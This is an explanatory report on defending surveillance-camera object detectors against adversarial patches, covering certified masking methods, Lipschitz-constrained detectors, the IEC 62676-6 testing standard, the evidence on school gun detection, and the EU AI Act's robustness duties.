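Patch certificates are proofs that hold even if an attacker changes the pixels within a limited area however they like. *DetectorGuard* (2021) reported the first such proof for object detectors, and *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) improved on it considerably.

ObjectSeeker draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it covers one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. Wherever an attacker's patch is, some line misses it, so one side of that line has no patch pixels. If the detector finds the object on that side, the attacker can't prevent the detection. The software then merges duplicate boxes by a rule that keeps at least one box on the object.

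Xiang and colleagues tested a square patch covering 1% of the picture, or 64 by 64 pixels in a 640-by-640 picture. On VOC, their stronger detector had a guaranteed recall of 68.0% when the patch was far from the object, 55.2% when it was close and 22.5% when it could be on top of the object. On COCO, the figures were 34.9%, 24.8% and 11.7%. This guarantees only that a box of the right class overlaps the object. Ordinary average precision fell by about one percentage point.

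ObjectSeeker's proof covers attacks that hide objects, but not attacks that create false ones. The method keeps the boxes from the full picture and adds any new ones from the halves, so a false person produced by a patch would normally stay in the output. DetectorGuard, which raises a warning when it detects signs that a patch is hiding something, can itself cause false alerts. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, it did so on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean pictures. At the 1.4% rate, a camera that checked every frame would wrongly flag about 18,000 frames a day.

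Certifying that a patch can't create a person is harder, because a patch that can contain any pixels can contain a perfect picture of a person. Suppose a system guarantees that no patch of 64 by 64 pixels will make it report someone in an empty yard. If a real person in the yard fits inside a square of that size, the camera's picture is identical to one an attacker could have made, so the system must ignore the person. With a 90-degree view and a picture 640 pixels wide, a person 1.8 metres tall fits inside the square from about 9 metres away. A single-picture guarantee against patches of that size would therefore make the camera useless for detecting people beyond that distance. Evidence from movement or another sensor might avoid the problem, because the patch would have to imitate that as well.

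The closest existing proof concerns labels for a whole picture. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and certifies the answers. A certified "no" for "person" would mean that no patch of the permitted size could add that label, but this would again sacrifice detection of small, distant people. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification by choosing more efficient masks. It leaves video and patches of unknown size, both features of real surveillance, to future work.

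Masking takes less computation than smoothing but is still slow on a camera. If Xiang and colleagues' setting of 30 lines means 30 in each direction, ObjectSeeker must run the detector 121 times per picture, which would take about eight seconds on the Austrian prototype. That is too slow for every frame but might be acceptable for checking an occasional alert.

### Detectors designed to be less sensitive

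A different approach limits how strongly the network reacts to any small change, so it needs no extra runs. A function g has a Lipschitz constant of L if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

for every input x and change δ. In words, the output can't change by more than L times the change in the input. For layers in sequence, multiplying their constants gives an upper limit for the whole network. Ten layers with a constant of 2 could amplify a change by up to 1,024 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 can't amplify it at all.

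In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an older detector, SSD, mostly from layers with a constant of 1. They tested it against several attacks, including one that makes the detector report nonexistent objects. The table shows the mAP before and after that attack.

| Data and size of change (L2 norm) | Standard SSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (VOC), 3.0 | 78.7% → 1.9% | 56.6% → 41.4% |
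| Driving (KITTI), 1.0 | 79.8% → 21.1% | 76.8% → 74.0% |
| Airport runways (LARD), 1.0 | 95.1% → 4.3% | 94.8% → 45.8% |

LipSSD loses a lot of accuracy on the 20-class collection of everyday photographs but very little on the two more specialised collections. A surveillance detector with only a few classes might be closer to the driving case, although the tests didn't include fixed cameras. The mAP scores also don't measure how often an attack makes the detector report people who aren't there, because they combine missed and false detections.

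These results come from tests and are not proofs. Lébé and colleagues leave the part that calculates box positions unconstrained, and say certified defences for detectors are still at an early stage. They chose SSD partly because some YOLO components are harder to constrain and constraining transformers' attention mechanism is an open problem. Training takes about twice as long, but the finished model runs at normal speed, which would suit an edge device better than processing thousands of noisy copies.

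### The video-analytics standard

Buyers have had little independent help in comparing products. When work on a standard began, the trade news site IFSEC Global reported that end users had no way to assess the options and that some products failed to meet expectations. On 18 February 2026, IEC, an international standards body for electrical equipment, published *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications*, part 6 of the series IEC 62676. It provides a common method for testing and grading real-time video analysis.

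The standard divides a system's capabilities into core ones, such as classifying an object or detecting which way it moves, and complex ones, such as detecting loitering or a perimeter intrusion. It combines these with a degree of difficulty based on conditions such as darkness, camera shake and partly hidden targets. The tester compares the system's alarms with a record of what happened in the footage. The standard has separate procedures for "sterile" zones, where nobody should be, and for busier places.

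A camera with a built-in detector may not accept recorded video, so the annexes describe showing it footage on an LED screen. This tests the lens, sensor and chip together. The test relies on the camera reacting to a picture of a person as it would to a real one, which is the same weakness that makes posters and projections work as attacks.

Another annex works through results with a confusion matrix, a table that counts correct alarms, false alarms, missed events and correctly ignored cases. Continuous video has no natural way to count correctly ignored cases. A quiet day could count as one case or as 1.3 million frames, which would give very different false positive rates. A buyer comparing two grades should therefore check that the testers counted the same way.

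None of the headings in the standard's table of contents mentions adversarial inputs, poisoned training data or confidence intervals. A good grade is therefore probably evidence that a detector performs well under ordinary conditions, not that it resists attack. The annexes list test sequences, including a Chinese industry collection and a Korean database. Testing every detector on the same footage makes results comparable, but a vendor with access to the footage could tune a detector to pass.

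The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), shows that the European standards body CENELEC approved the text without changes on 25 March 2026. National bodies must adopt it by 30 April 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by 30 April 2029. Adoption doesn't oblige camera makers to have anything tested, and IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies.

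The standard builds on earlier government-backed schemes. Britain's i-LIDS programme supplied scenarios for sterile zones, parked vehicles and tracking across several cameras. Korea contributed an evaluation method for loitering, intrusion and abandoned objects. Its bibliography lists a Korean test framework from 2016 and a Chinese one from 2015.

### How little is known about gun detection

Independent data on camera-based gun detection are scarce. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the technology's limits, says in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. There is little or no evidence that such systems have prevented a shooting.

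ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of camera-days, false alerts and missed guns. Omnilert says more than 600 schools use its software. The company says its system didn't detect the gun in the Nashville school shooting because no camera running the software had it in view. A fair test should count such cases separately from visible guns that the system missed, since a better detector would help only when the gun is visible.

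The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school districts used AI video analysis to look for weapons and six were considering it. Two districts gave prices, which averaged $3,000 per school to start, plus $100 to $300 per camera each year. The report says that no system it discusses is 100% accurate and that a person must verify every alert, but it gives no error rates. The center plans to gather formal evaluations of accuracy and bias for a final report, due on 1 December 2026.

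Much of the missing evidence would take fairly little work to produce. A fleet the size of Baltimore County's accumulates 28,500 camera-days every three days, so a district could calculate its false-alert rate from counts it already has and publish them. To measure how often the system misses guns, testers could carry replicas past the cameras in an empty school. By the rule of three, 60 passes without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the system misses at most 5% of guns under those conditions.

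Regulators can also demand evidence after a product is on sale. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that barred Evolv, which makes AI-based walk-through weapon scanners, from making unsupported claims about its products and gave schools the option to cancel their contracts. The principle that a company must support its claims would apply equally to cameras, though Evolv's scanners use a different kind of sensor.

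### The EU AI Act

In the EU, the AI Act will make some of this testing a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must state their accuracy and how the maker measured it. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison the training data or pretrained components, or that use inputs designed to make the model err. In principle, this covers most of the backdoors and adversarial patches described earlier.

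Article 15 doesn't set a maximum error rate, a unit or a confidence level. A maker could presumably declare an mAP, from which a school or a shop could learn very little about how many false alerts to expect. Under the Act, the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which might eventually fill the gap.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The clearest surveillance example is remote biometric identification where the law permits it, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The list also includes systems that recognise emotions, sort people by sensitive characteristics, monitor workers' performance and behaviour, watch for cheating in exams, or detect and identify people in border control.

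Ordinary detection of people, vehicles or guns isn't on the list, so many of the cameras discussed here would probably fall outside Article 15. The list does include systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, which might cover a gun detector that automatically calls the police but not one that only notifies a guard. Safety components of critical infrastructure are also high-risk, and an intrusion detector at a power station might count as one. The classification depends on the intended use, so the same detector could be high-risk at one site and not at another.

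Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027 and cover connected cameras whether or not their use is high-risk.
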